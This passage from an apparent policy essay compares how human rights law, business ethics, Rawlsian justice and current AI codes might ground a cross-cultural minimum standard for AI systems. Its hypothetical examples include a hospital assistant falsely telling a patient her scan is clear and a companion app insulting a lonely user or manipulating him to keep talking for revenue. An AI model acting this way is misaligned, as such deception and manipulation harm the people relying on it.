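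The governments at the world conference in June agreed on a sentence that both camps could accept. The United Nations' *Vienna Declaration and Programme of Action* (1993) repeats the Bangkok phrase about particularities almost word for word, but makes it a subordinate clause. States must bear these differences in mind, but have a duty to protect all human rights whatever their political, economic and cultural systems. The Bangkok text had stated universality first and then qualified it by culture. Reversing the order put the emphasis on universality, and each side could still quote its own half. The wording doesn't specify how much a particular culture may change a particular right, so somebody has to decide that case by case.

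### Judges who leave room for local morals

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, people can take their own government to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The judges decide these cases but leave each government some latitude, called the margin of appreciation, in how it applies a right.

The leading case concerns *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish book that gave schoolchildren frank advice about sex. Richard Handyside published it in England in 1971. The police seized the copies they could find, and magistrates fined him £50 under the obscenity laws. He complained that Britain had violated his freedom of expression. In the *Handyside Case* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights reasoned that Europe had no common conception of morals, and that national authorities were better placed than foreign judges to say what protecting morals required in their country.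 By 13 votes to 1, it found that Britain had kept within its margin of discretion, although readers in most of Western Europe could buy the book freely. Foster's *Fifty years after Handyside* describes this margin as wide.

Britain had latitude but could not define the right for itself. In his separate opinion, which is in the legal database Lexploria, Judge Hermann Mosler insisted that the judges must check whether a state has overstepped its margin and so broken the common standard. He was the only judge to dissent on free expression. The police had seized fewer than a tenth of the copies, and he doubted that such an ineffective measure could be necessary.

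Five years later, in *Dudgeon v United Kingdom* (1981), the judges this time found a violation, by 15 votes to 4. Sex between men was still a crime in Northern Ireland, and the police had searched Jeffrey Dudgeon's home in Belfast and questioned him for hours about his private life. The government argued that most people in Northern Ireland opposed changing the law. The judges accepted that this was relevant and that moral opinion there differed from opinion in London. But they gave the government less latitude than in Handyside's case because the law concerned one of the most intimate parts of a person's life. They also noted that most other member states no longer punished such conduct, and that the authorities in Northern Ireland had largely stopped enforcing the law against men over 21. Britain changed the law the following year.

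The width of a state's margin depends on what the right protects, why the state restricts it, and how far European countries agree. The right is meant to stay the same while the ways of meeting it vary, just as informing two patients may take different wording because a softened phrase might inform one and mislead the other. A state that exceeds its margin must stop the violation and pay any compensation the judges award, and other European governments check that it does.

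Critics argue that judges can use the margin of appreciation to avoid protecting anyone. The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti wrote in 1999 that it is most dangerous for minorities, because they lose local votes and need an outside court. If that court defers to local opinion, it leaves them with the decision of the majority that outvoted them. Agreement among states doesn't always narrow the margin. In *A, B and C v Ireland* (2010), the judges acknowledged that a substantial majority of European countries allowed abortion on wider grounds than Ireland did. They still gave Ireland a broad margin because of the moral views of its people, and by 11 votes to 6 rejected the complaints of two women who had travelled to England for abortions. The third woman won, but only because Ireland had given her no workable way to find out whether she qualified for a legal abortion there.

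But relying on other countries' laws is risky too. A judge who did so in 1950 could have upheld Northern Ireland's ban on sex between men because many other countries had similar bans.

### Joining a treaty with exceptions

A treaty reservation gives a state more freedom than a margin of appreciation does, because the state writes its own exception. When it joins the treaty, it declares that a provision will not bind it, or will bind it only in part. Reservations come close to letting the minimum differ from country to country.

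The 1979 Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW) had 189 parties in February 2025 (UN Geneva, 2025). It has also attracted more reservations than any other core UN human rights treaty, according to the Swedish Gender Equality Agency's *The Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women* (2025). Around 60 countries have made reservations to all or part of Article 16, on equality in marriage and family life. Some governments have accepted whole articles only as far as those articles agree with Islamic law, without saying where the two conflict.

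CEDAW forbids reservations that are incompatible with its "object and purpose", but gives nobody the power to enforce this. De Pauw (2013) explains in *Women's rights* that each state judges other states' reservations for itself and has twelve months to object. In 1998 the committee of 23 experts that monitors the treaty declared reservations to Article 16 impermissible, whether made for national, traditional, religious or cultural reasons, but its opinion is not binding.

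Objections to reservations usually have little legal effect. The objecting state normally accepts that the treaty is in force between the two countries, except for the disputed provision. In a trade treaty that would hurt, because each side could withhold the benefit from the other. But if the Netherlands objects to another country's reservation about divorce, women in that country gain no new right, and Dutch women keep theirs.

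Some courts and committees have tried a stronger remedy called severance, striking out the invalid reservation and holding the state to the whole treaty. The European Court of Human Rights did this to Switzerland in 1988. France, Britain and the United States protested when a UN committee claimed the same approach applied to a worldwide treaty. De Pauw shares part of their concern, because a state might never have joined without its reservation, and severance would then bind it to terms it had not accepted.

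*Social Pressure in the International Human Rights Regime* (Boyes, Eldredge and colleagues, 2023) counts 597 objections that states lodged to reservations under the main human rights treaties up to 2014, including 228 under CEDAW. In 419 cases, the objecting state complained that the reservation went against the treaty's purpose, and in 348 that it invoked domestic or religious law. Only 24 countries had ever objected to a CEDAW reservation, and all of them were European except Canada and Mexico. Pakistan received the most objections across all the treaties, and most of the other countries near the top of the list were also predominantly Muslim. These figures give some support to the suspicion that universal standards let Europe supervise everyone else, although the objectors may still be right about the reservations.

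The drafters of CEDAW had considered a stricter rule. Denmark proposed modelling it on the treaty against racial discrimination, which treats a reservation as invalid if two-thirds of the parties object. With 187 parties, the number when De Pauw wrote, invalidating a reservation would have taken 125 objections, about five times as many countries as had ever objected to one. More governments might object if their objections could invalidate a reservation, but most had never done so.

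Persuasion seems to work better. Boyes and colleagues found that states were more likely to withdraw a reservation when more governments had objected to it, and in years when a treaty committee was reviewing their record. They controlled for domestic politics, but domestic campaigners may target the same reservations as foreign governments, which makes the two kinds of pressure hard to separate.

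### Moral free space for companies

Companies do not join human rights treaties, and a firm operating in thirty countries can't ask a court in advance which local customs it may follow. Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee, two American business ethicists, developed a theory for this situation, most fully in *Ties That Bind* (1999). They imagine people agreeing on how business communities should make their rules. Since nobody can foresee every market, these people would let each industry, company or country write many of its own norms, a freedom Donaldson and Dunfee call "moral free space". A local norm is binding if most members of the community really accept it, they can object or leave, and it doesn't violate a hypernorm, a principle basic enough to judge all other norms by.

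Suppose a company sells scanners to private hospitals in Japan, where firms commonly send clients gifts in midsummer and at the end of the year. It sends a hospital's purchasing manager a box of fruit. Her employer knows and doesn't object, rival suppliers send similar gifts, and the gift is too small to affect which scanner she chooses. Managers from a country with stricter habits might feel uneasy, but the custom belongs in moral free space.

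A health ministry official abroad asks a company for $20,000 to approve a purchase, and the company's local agent explains that everyone pays. Donaldson and Dunfee would first ask whether people there accept this custom or merely put up with it. The official's wish to keep the payment secret suggests that they don't accept it, and his country's laws almost certainly forbid it. Even if the whole industry approved, he would be selling a decision he is supposed to make for the public. Donaldson and Dunfee argue that this violates a hypernorm protecting citizens' participation in politics, and that bribery also undermines the efficient use of a society's resources. The company should refuse and accept that it may lose the sale.

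The theory is less helpful when a customs clerk wants $20 to release the scanner this week instead of next month. The United States and Britain both condemn bribery, but American law against foreign bribery exempts payments that speed up routine official actions, while Britain's Bribery Act of 2010 does not. A manager who asked whether the hypernorm against bribery covers this payment would get different answers from American and British lawyers.

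Under the theory, the company's own managers decide whether a local norm is permissible. No judge reviews their decision, and a mistake has no consequence unless it also breaks a law or becomes a scandal. States impose penalties where they have agreed on them. For example, the German company Siemens paid American and German authorities about $1.6 billion in 2008 to settle cases over bribes in many countries.

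Critics have mostly attacked the hypernorms, which are hard to identify. Donaldson and Dunfee decline to give a complete list. They offer eleven kinds of evidence, such as support from major religions, global industry standards or the laws of many countries, and propose that managers presume a principle to be a hypernorm if at least two kinds support it. This test is weak enough that slavery would have passed it in 1750. The presumption can be challenged, but only with a moral argument that the list doesn't contain.

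Equality between men and women is a harder test of Donaldson and Dunfee's theory than bribery. Don Mayer and Anita Cava raised sex discrimination as a problem for the theory in 1995, when it was still new. A company deciding whether to follow a local custom of not promoting women could cite CEDAW's 189 parties as evidence of a hypernorm against it, but a rival could cite the reservations some of those parties made to the treaty. Donaldson and Dunfee's test would probably favour equality, since other kinds of evidence also support it, even though some of the governments whose signatures it counts have declared objections.

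### What agreement cost, and what happened afterwards

Drafters got wide agreement partly by asking less of states. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 left out the reasons for the rights it listed, and binding treaties followed only in 1966. CEDAW, the UN convention on women's rights, lets states join with reservations, or exceptions to particular terms, and 189 have joined. Its Optional Protocol, a separate treaty, allows no reservations and lets women complain directly to CEDAW's expert committee. Only about 115 states have joined the protocol, even though they may opt out of the committee's power to open inquiries. Some of the others may dislike the complaints procedure more than the ban on reservations, so the gap between 115 and 189 is only a rough measure of how much allowing reservations increases membership.

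Allowing exceptions brings in more signatures, but whether that is worthwhile depends on what the signatories then do. *The Three R's of CEDAW Commitment* (Kreutzer and Mitchell, 2024) compared countries from 1981 to 2019 and found that women's rights were less likely to improve where the government had joined with reservations. States with worse records also tended to make reservations to the most important articles. Governments that expect to change little have the most reason to make reservations, so part of the difference probably reflects their intentions. The paper uses statistical models designed to correct for this, but no model can fully account for a government's intentions.

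Joining a treaty without reservations does little to guarantee that a state will follow it. UNHCR's table of parties to the *Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination Against Women* (CEDAW) shows that Afghanistan joined in 2003 without a reservation. The Taliban took power in 2021 and imposed a series of oppressive decrees on women. In September 2024, Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands announced that they intended to take Afghanistan to the International Court of Justice under CEDAW (Sweeney, 2025, *Gender Equality and State Responsibility*). The United States has never ratified the treaty, so using ratification to measure how countries treat women would rank Afghanistan above the United States.

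The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine deals directly with the patient who asks about her scan. It entitles everyone to know any information collected about their health, and requires doctors to respect the wishes of people who would rather not know. It also lets national law restrict both rights in exceptional cases, in the patient's interests. About thirty countries have ratified it, but Britain and Germany have not signed it. Türkiye has been a party since 2004, with no reservation on this point, yet most of the Turkish caregivers mentioned earlier wanted to keep a poor prognosis from the patient. Neither the treaty nor the caregivers' answers can show what the doctors did.

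## Where the comparison between AI systems and institutions fails

Human rights treaties bind states, and Donaldson and Dunfee wrote their hypernorms for companies. People who want a minimum standard for AI systems often extend such rules by analogy. They argue that institutions with great power over people have to meet certain standards in every culture, and that AI systems should meet similar standards because they now have comparable power.

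Power explains why people need protection, but institutions have some of their duties for other reasons. A court publishes its rulings partly because people can't choose another court and have to plan their lives around the law. If a duty depends on a feature that AI systems lack, they don't acquire that duty just by having similar power.

### AI as part of the basic structure

Rawls called a society's main institutions, taken together, its "basic structure". They include its constitution, economy and families, and they shape people's life chances from birth. He applied his principles of justice to this structure and left people fairly free to pursue their own aims within it. Gabriel (2022) argues in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* that AI is now part of the basic structure. In his view, major institutions consist of people and technology working together, so a system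 that helps to decide who gets parole, a loan or a welfare payment is part of the institution.

Rawls singled out the basic structure partly because many fair bargains can add up to an unfair society, in which the poor have to take whatever the rich offer. Some institutions therefore have to keep correcting this unfairness, and Gabriel points out that algorithms now do part of this work when they assess people for benefits or credit. Rawls's other reason was that the basic structure deeply affects people's lives, which is also true of a system that can end someone's food subsidy.

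Himmelreich and Lim's *AI and Structural Injustice* describes an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's medical costs accurately, but the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. The number of Black patients who received extra care was less than half what it should have been. A hospital with no prejudiced doctors would have made the same mistake.

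Gabriel concludes that whoever deploys such a system has to justify it in terms that people with different beliefs can accept, and that private goals such as profit are not enough. Developers have to test it first and explain its performance without jargon. The system should respect basic liberties, promote fair opportunity and leave the worst-off at least as well off as any alternative design would.

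These principles are for a liberal democracy, which limits their use as a minimum for every culture. Westerstrand (2025), in *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems*, extends Gabriel's argument to technology companies but acknowledges that Rawls's theory has limits in global settings, especially non-democratic ones. Rawls asked much less of other societies than of his own. Even if Gabriel is right about a welfare algorithm in Norway, he has not shown what one in Saudi Arabia must do.

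Gabriel's argument is also weaker outside major institutions. He thinks search engines and recommendation systems probably affect people deeply enough to count, but he is less sure that they help keep society's bargains fair. He calls the case for extending the principles to them "somewhat inconclusive", though he still holds that AI anywhere must be compatible with just institutions. Some philosophers would exclude private companies from the basic structure because companies can't legally coerce people, and would have the state regulate them instead. Westerstrand replies that regulation alone can't cope with companies that now have so much influence over people's lives. Himmelreich and Lim regard AI's place in the basic structure as an open question.

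Gabriel conceded in 2020 that philosophers built these theories for the state, and that human rights mainly govern relations between states and individuals. He found it unclear how such rights would guide an artificial agent. But he also cited the philosopher Henry Shue, who saw human rights as social guarantees against "standard threats" and noted that these threats change over time. New technology may therefore entitle people to new protections.

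Shue's argument doesn't depend on AI systems resembling states. Patients need protection from being told falsely that their scan is clear, whether by a ministry, a doctor or a machine. The differences between these sources still affect who should provide the protection and how.

### Members and a home culture

Most institutions get their norms from their members' expectations. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) reproduces a table from organisation theory that shows where the norms of different institutions come from. Families base their norms on membership of the household, religions on membership of the congregation, states on citizenship, professions on membership of an association, and companies on employment. Only markets base theirs on self-interest.

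An AI model has no members in any of these senses. A patient in Jeddah who uses an assistant from a Californian company has no say in how the company trains it. The model also lacks the kind of home culture a court has, even if most of its training data come from one part of the world.

European judges allow Britain a margin of appreciation because British authorities know the British public and answer to it. A developer that adapts its assistant to Saudi customs can't claim the same latitude, because the Saudi public hasn't asked it to interpret those customs.

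A hospital in Jeddah has local patients, staff and regulators, so it can fill this gap better than the developer. Any latitude should therefore belong to the hospital. But as Sarkar and Faik point out, different companies may control different parts of one system. The company that sells a product may decide which conversations are used in later training, while the developer of the underlying model controls the training method. A hospital might be entitled to change how its assistant refers patients to a doctor but find that the developer has locked this behaviour. Or the developer might let the hospital switch off a safeguard that every patient needs. Their contract should specify what each may change.

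### Learned conduct and public rules

Citizens can read a law before it affects them and quote it to an official who ignores it. Rawls thought just institutions need this kind of publicity so that people can know and accept what shapes their lives. A developer can also publish rules for its model, but these describe what the developer is aiming for, while the model acts on what it has learned from examples and feedback.

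*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) criticises developers for describing values in ordinary language and leaving the model to interpret them, without any account of what values are or how they fit together. A model may therefore break its published rules. States also break their own laws, but a judge can at least order an official to apply the law as written.

Testing can fill part of the gap by estimating how often failures happen, but it can't prove that they never do. Suppose testers ask the hospital's assistant about 1,000 scans that show cancer, and it never says that one is clear. An assistant that lied in 0.3% of such cases would still pass all 1,000 tests about 5% of the time. The testers can't confidently rule out a rate of three lies per thousand, or 3,000 in a million such conversations. To rule out one lie per million with the same confidence, they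 would need about three million tests without a failure, and the test questions would have to resemble what patients ask.

A minimum standard for AI therefore has to specify how much evidence of compliance is enough. Developers can publish their test results along with their rules, and hospitals can repeat the tests in their patients' languages. A hospital can also use a conventional program to intercept every question about a scan and refer the patient to her doctor. Such a program is something like a public rule because anyone can inspect it, but it works only if it recognises the question.

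### Offices and answerability

A welfare officer has legally defined powers and has to give reasons for her decisions, and her superiors can overrule or dismiss her. A chatbot can produce reasons on request, but they may not be what led to its answer, and it has no career to lose. Whoever answers for a decision must be able to correct it and bear the consequences, so we can't infer from institutions' duty to answer for their decisions that AI systems have the same duty.

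Himmelreich and Lim distinguish deserving blame from having to put something right. Someone who accidentally spills water on a friend's laptop may not deserve blame, but still owes the friend a repair. Likewise, a hospital can owe a patient a correction and compensation for an error that nobody there could have foreseen.

The law can make the deploying body fill this gap. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Medical errors may be harder to settle, since the hospital can blame the developer's model while the developer blames how the hospital set it up. A law could avoid this by naming the body that patients complain to and letting that body recover its costs from the others later. The assistant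 should tell patients who that body is and how to reach it.

### Private conversations and the freedom to leave

Many people deal with an AI system alone, so they can't see how it treats anyone else. *Justice and AI Fairness* (Silva, 2025) gives the example of prisoners whom an algorithm has helped keep in jail. Each refusal of parole may look like bad luck until people from the same community compare their experiences and notice a pattern. Silva draws on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who valued meetings where people described wrongs each had endured alone. At such meetings, women began to recognise behaviour that others had dismissed as flirting, and named it sexual harassment.

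Complaints and publicity help to keep courts and councils honest, but they may not do the same for AI systems in private conversations. A button for reporting bias collects complaints but doesn't let users compare them. A developer may be able to find patterns across millions of conversations, but it has little reason to publicise its own failures, and reading the conversations invades users' privacy. A hospital could ask patients for permission to let an outside reviewer read a sample of their conversations.

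Users' freedom to leave is a reason to ask less of AI systems than of states. People are born into a society's basic structure and can rarely escape it, whereas someone who finds a chatbot too chatty can try another. Requiring every developer to justify its chatbot's sense of humour to the whole public would be excessive.

Leaving a provider protects only people who know something is wrong and have somewhere else to go. A woman who wrongly believes her scan is clear has no reason to change hospitals, and if she does, the next hospital may use the same model. Competition can therefore replace many rules about style, but not a rule against deception. A hospital can restore some of the patient's choice by letting her speak to a person instead of the AI system.

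### The same error in every country

Suppose 10,000 hospitals each write their own policy on telling patients about scans, and each has a 1% chance of writing a disastrous one. On average, 100 hospitals will do so, and the others may notice and warn them. Now suppose they all use one model, which has a 1% chance of a disastrous flaw. The average number of failures is still 100, but either no hospital fails or all 10,000 do. If they all fail, there is no hospital with a better policy to warn them.

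States can tolerate one another's different policies partly because a mistake in one country usually stays there. This reason doesn't apply to a model that every country uses, because a flaw in it can affect them all. This supports a stricter standard for widely used models than for any single state, at least for serious errors.

The developer can fill this gap better than any hospital, because it can correct its model everywhere within days. A treaty committee has no comparable power over states. But the developer can spread a bad correction just as fast, so hospitals need time to test an update before relying on it.

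### Can a machine humiliate anyone?

In *The Decent Society* (1996), the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit defines a decent society as one whose institutions do not humiliate people, and a civilised society as one whose members do not humiliate one another. IWM's *Trust in the Decent Society* includes the people who act for institutions, such as police officers, judges, clerks and doctors. Margalit wrote his central standard for institutions, but it seems easy to apply to chatbots.

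Margalit defines humiliation as any behaviour or condition that gives a person a sound reason to consider their self-respect injured. Whether someone has been humiliated therefore doesn't depend on whether they feel humiliated. The forms he describes include treating people as animals or machines, depriving them of control over important parts of their lives, and excluding them from the human community.

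The political theorist Steven Lukes doubts that one concept can cover so much mistreatment, and in *Humiliation and the Politics of Identity* he finds four difficulties with Margalit's account. Translation is another difficulty, because the usual Filipino word for humiliation, *paghiyâ*, comes from a word that also covers shame and embarrassment, as Lagasca-Hiloma explains. *Yurak* is closer to what Margalit means, but Lagasca-Hiloma finds even that hard to apply to Filipino institutions, because of cultural values that emphasise respect, equality and fairness. If a developer used *paghiyâ* to ask Filipino users whether its chatbot had humiliated them, it might learn mostly about embarrassment.

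Humiliation in Margalit's sense also has to come from someone whose rejection matters. The philosopher Philip Pettit, quoted on the blog emptywheel, compares losing one's honour to being shut out of conversation with others, "to be denied a voice or to be refused an ear". A parrot that screeches an insult doesn't shut anyone out, because it isn't a member of society. A chatbot isn't one either, so its opinion of someone, if it has one, carries no authority.

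A review on the website of the bookseller World of Books describes humiliation as a justified feeling that someone else's "actions or omissions" signal such a rejection. Margalit argued that only human beings can humiliate, though they can do so without intending to. A flood doesn't humiliate its victims, but officials who leave them to live in filth might. By this reasoning, a chatbot can't humiliate anyone by itself, but the people who put it between an institution and the public can humiliate through it.

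### A welfare office and a companion app

Suppose a welfare office closes its counter and has a chatbot handle every claim. A man who has lost his job applies for help with his rent. The chatbot asks who sleeps in his flat, tells him his answers don't match the office's records, and asks again. When he tries to explain, it thanks him for his patience and repeats the question. His payments stop, and he can't find anyone to speak to.

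The man has good reason to consider his self-respect injured. The office has treated him as a paperwork problem, it controls whether he keeps his home, and nobody in his own country's government will listen to him. The chatbot's politeness doesn't change this, and he might have preferred a rude chatbot that passed him to an official within a minute.

The man's case may not be unusual. Gabriel cites the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who found that marginalised people have to hand over more data to get benefits, and that this data exposes them to extra suspicion.

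Margalit's standard transfers to this case because the office has to provide an official who can change the decision. The chatbot has to pass the man on to that official when he asks, and should request only information that his claim requires. Countries may disagree about which questions are insulting and still agree on these requirements.

The same man also talks every evening to a companion app, a program that acts as a friend. One night it tells him that he is pathetic and nobody could love him. This may hurt him more than anything the welfare office did. But the app can't deny him a right or exclude him from anything, and he can delete it. If the insult was an accident of training, the company may have been careless, but nobody judged him or rejected him on society's behalf.

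The company's responsibility is greater if it designed the app to exploit his loneliness. Edelman and colleagues describe how a user's wish for meaningful connection can turn into "daily active users" for a platform and then into quarterly revenue. If the app begs him to stay whenever he says goodnight, because longer conversations earn more money, the company is using his need for friendship to control him. This comes close to humiliation as Margalit understands it, even if every message is affectionate. But "manipulation" describes the wrong better, and a rule against manipulating users applies whether or not the company is an institution.

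The same model could run both the welfare office's service and the companion app, so a minimum standard for the model can't settle whether it humiliates people, which also depends on what authority backs it. If the welfare office required claimants to confide in the companion app before it would pay them, the office would be accountable for the app as well.

### Rawls and single decisions

Silva questions whether Rawls's theory can help with individual AI decisions at all. Rawls's principles are for assessing how a whole society arranges its institutions, and Silva calls it "too big a jump" to go straight from them to limits on what an algorithm may produce. Some researchers have applied Rawls's principle about the worst-off to race and gender, although Rawls was comparing groups by income.

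Rawls also had an account of how an unjust society should improve, but he judged each step by whether it led towards a just society as a whole. On Silva's reading, this account could permit people to keep a racist practice, or even introduce a new one, if that were the only route to full justice. It wasn't designed to determine whether a particular decision wronged someone, such as a prisoner who loses parole because of a biased algorithm.

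This criticism counts more against engineers who build Rawls's principles into an algorithm than against Gabriel, who mostly assesses the institutions that use AI. But it matters a lot for a minimum standard, which has to cover individual acts. A hospital could treat its poorest patients better than any other hospital in the country does and still tell one of them that her scan is clear when it isn't.

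Silva prefers Young's theory because it begins with the power that some social groups have over others. But Young wrote about groups in American society, such as Black Americans, Latinos and women. In India, researchers would also need to ask about caste, and elsewhere about clan or sect. Young's method could be used in more countries than her list of groups, since people in each country can compare their own experiences and say which groups an AI system treats worse.

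### Roles, products and internal institutions

Professional ethics already covers individual acts towards individual people. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should meet standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake in a role should help negotiate its standards. A nurse shouldn't tell a patient that her scan is clear when it isn't, whether or not the hospital is just, and an assistant that does part of a nurse's job could follow the same rule.

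Roles vary with time and place, however, as American doctors showed when they changed their policy on cancer diagnoses. Professions also rely on training, licences and the threat of expulsion, which a developer would have to replace with tests and legal penalties. A general-purpose assistant may also act as a tutor, a lawyer's clerk and a friend to the same person in one afternoon. Role standards are therefore most useful for the requirements that a hospital or school adds to the minimum, and the minimum itself should prohibit conduct that no role may permit.

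Product safety avoids most of these problems because it doesn't compare the product to a person or an institution. A kettle's maker has to prevent it from electrocuting people in both Jeddah and Los Angeles, and the question of which community the kettle belongs to doesn't arise. Safety engineers are used to working with failure rates, and manufacturers can recall every copy of a faulty product. This approach suits dangers such as instructions for making a nerve agent.

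It works less well for deception, because whether a phrase misleads depends on who hears it. A lie may also leave no injury to measure. If a woman dies peacefully, believing she is healthy, a safety inspector might find nothing wrong with the product, even though the hospital's deception took away her chance to say goodbye.

Edelman and colleagues want to change institutions and AI systems together, which they call full-stack alignment. They argue that an AI system can serve its operator perfectly and still do harm when the operator's goals conflict with other people's. To prevent this, they propose "thick models of value", which would record why people value something and how it relates to their social roles, as well as what they choose. Such a model might distinguish a patient's lasting wish to know the truth from momentary panic at hearing it. They acknowledge that these models are still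 mostly theoretical. Using full-stack alignment as a shared minimum would also require countries to agree on how hospitals and markets should work, which is much harder than agreeing on what an assistant may not do.

In *Alignment as Institutional Design*, Chai (2026) proposes building the institution into the AI system. Chai compares current training methods to a city without property rights, where police have to supervise every exchange. In the alternative, five internal modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation, would compete for computing resources. The designer would set up the competition so that the option that used the fewest resources for each module was also good behaviour. Chai doesn't expect perfection, and aims only to make bad behaviour disadvantageous, easy to detect and possible to correct.

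Chai borrows the economist Douglass North's definition of an institution as a constraint that people devise to structure human interaction. But modules aren't people, so it's uncertain how much of what economists know about property and trade applies to them. Making an action use up computing is also a weaker constraint than prohibiting it. If a lie uses five units of a module's computing and gains it six, the module is better off lying. Designers could make lying use more computing, but they would first have to decide that no gain can justify the lie, and they can't derive that decision from economics or from the competition between modules.

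## What published AI codes and laws agree on

Governments and companies began writing rules for AI systems without first settling whether those systems are more like institutions, professionals or tools. If rules from very different places prohibit the same conduct, that is some evidence that a common minimum is possible. Early comparisons counted the principles that codes shared, such as fairness. Newer laws and company codes prohibit particular acts, which makes their differences easier to see.

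### Counting principles

Researchers compare codes by content analysis. They search for documents, decide which ones qualify, draw up a list of themes, and record which themes appear in each document. Every step can affect the resulting count. A search in English misses codes that exist only in Arabic. A sentence like "users should know when they are talking to a machine" might go under transparency, honesty or autonomy. A code that mentions privacy once usually counts for as much as one that discusses it for ten pages.

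Two people can check the coding by reading the same documents separately, but when a theme is common, their rate of agreement makes the coding look more reliable than it is. Suppose each of them finds fairness in 90 of 100 documents, and they give the same verdict on 86. If they marked documents at random at those rates, they would still agree on about 82, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A statistic called kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible above chance. Here it is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, which is poor.

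The review mentioned earlier, *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019) by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, is the best-known count of the principles in AI guidelines. Besides transparency, four principles appeared in more than half of its 84 documents: justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Dignity, which the Parliament of the World's Religions made its starting point, appeared in only 13.

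The United States and Britain together produced more than a third of the sample, and African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations. The team searched in English, French, German, Italian and Greek, so it could easily have missed codes in Chinese or Spanish. It also found that documents often used the same word to mean different things. In some, "transparency" meant that companies should publish their source code, while in others it meant that they should explain how they used data or admit a system's limitations.

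*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) warns that agreement on principles can hide disagreement about what they mean. It notes that many AI codes resemble the principles of medical ethics, and argues that those principles work in medicine for reasons that don't apply to AI development. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health, and they have a long professional history, tested ways of putting principles into practice, and licensing bodies that can punish them. AI developers have much less of this. Two companies can both endorse fairness when one means applying the same formula to everyone and the other means correcting for past discrimination, and they may never have to find out that they disagree.

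A later and larger review, *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023) by Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues, sorted 200 documents from 37 countries under 17 principles. Transparency was again the most common principle, appearing in 82.5% of the documents. But fewer than 5% of the documents came from South America, Africa and Oceania, so the complaint about whose views were included still largely applied.

### Five current texts

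Comparing prohibitions avoids some of these problems, because a reader can check whether two texts would forbid the same act. Five texts cover a wide range of authors.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* has the broadest support. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted it in November 2021, but it is not legally binding. The United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, was not a member at the time.

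Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act lists prohibited practices. Since February 2025 it has applied to companies and public bodies, though not to systems used only for military or national security purposes. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment adds bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

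China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa translated all 32 articles in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The rules cover services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to offer continuing emotional interaction, such as companion apps. They exclude customer service, question answering and work assistants that don't do this. Companies must also follow China's older and broader rules on generative AI, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

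The remaining two texts come from developers. The red lines in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) are in an overview written mainly for human readers. They are promises about how OpenAI will let people use its models, and the rest of the document contains instructions for the models. OpenAI updated the Spec on 18 August 2026, and the summary in its *Model Release Notes* lists no change to the red lines.

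Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* mainly for its model, Claude. Anthropic mostly prefers good judgement to strict rules, but it sets a few "hard constraints" that Claude should never break, even if someone convinces it that ethics requires otherwise. Anthropic thinks clear rules make most sense where errors are very costly, where judgement may not be reliable enough, or where people would exploit the lack of a firm commitment. These are also good reasons for including a rule in a minimum standard.

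| | UNESCO | EU AI Act | China's rules | OpenAI's red lines | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | States, but not legally | Developers, users of AI at work, and public bodies, by law | Companies offering the service, by law | The developer, by its own promise | The system, through training |
| Mass-casualty weapons | No specific rule; people should keep life-and-death decisions | No specific ban; makers of the most capable models must reduce systemic risks | No specific ban; forbids promoting terrorism or inciting crime | Forbids help | Forbids help, as a hard constraint |
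| Sexual abuse material | No specific rule | Forbids it from December 2026 | Forbids all obscene and pornographic content | Forbids it | Forbids it, as a hard constraint |
| Manipulation | Asks states to watch for abuse of cognitive biases | Forbids it if significant harm is likely | Forbids inducing dependence or unreasonable decisions that harm the user | Forbids it, without defining it | Forbids it, but not as a hard constraint |
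| Surveillance | Opposes mass surveillance | Forbids some uses, with exceptions for police | Limits how companies use conversations, not what the state may watch | Forbids mass surveillance | No hard constraint; privacy is one value to weigh |
| Deception about being an AI | People should be able to tell | Companies must tell people, unless it is obvious | Companies must tell people | No red line | The model may not deny it to someone who sincerely asks |
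| Political speech | Asks states to protect free expression | No rule on opinions; forbids inferring them from biometric data | Forbids content that attacks the socialist system or its core values | Forbids eroding participation in civic life | Even-handed by default; businesses can change this |

The EU requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine, a rule separate from its list of prohibited practices. Companies had to comply from 2 August 2026, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, which also says that several American states have passed similar laws. This disclosure rule is the closest the five texts come to agreeing on a specific requirement, and complying would cost a company very little.

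OpenAI's main red lines cover all deployments of its models, but Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Anyone relying on the constitution as a minimum standard would need to know which of its rules still apply to the specialised ones.

### The same prohibition in practice

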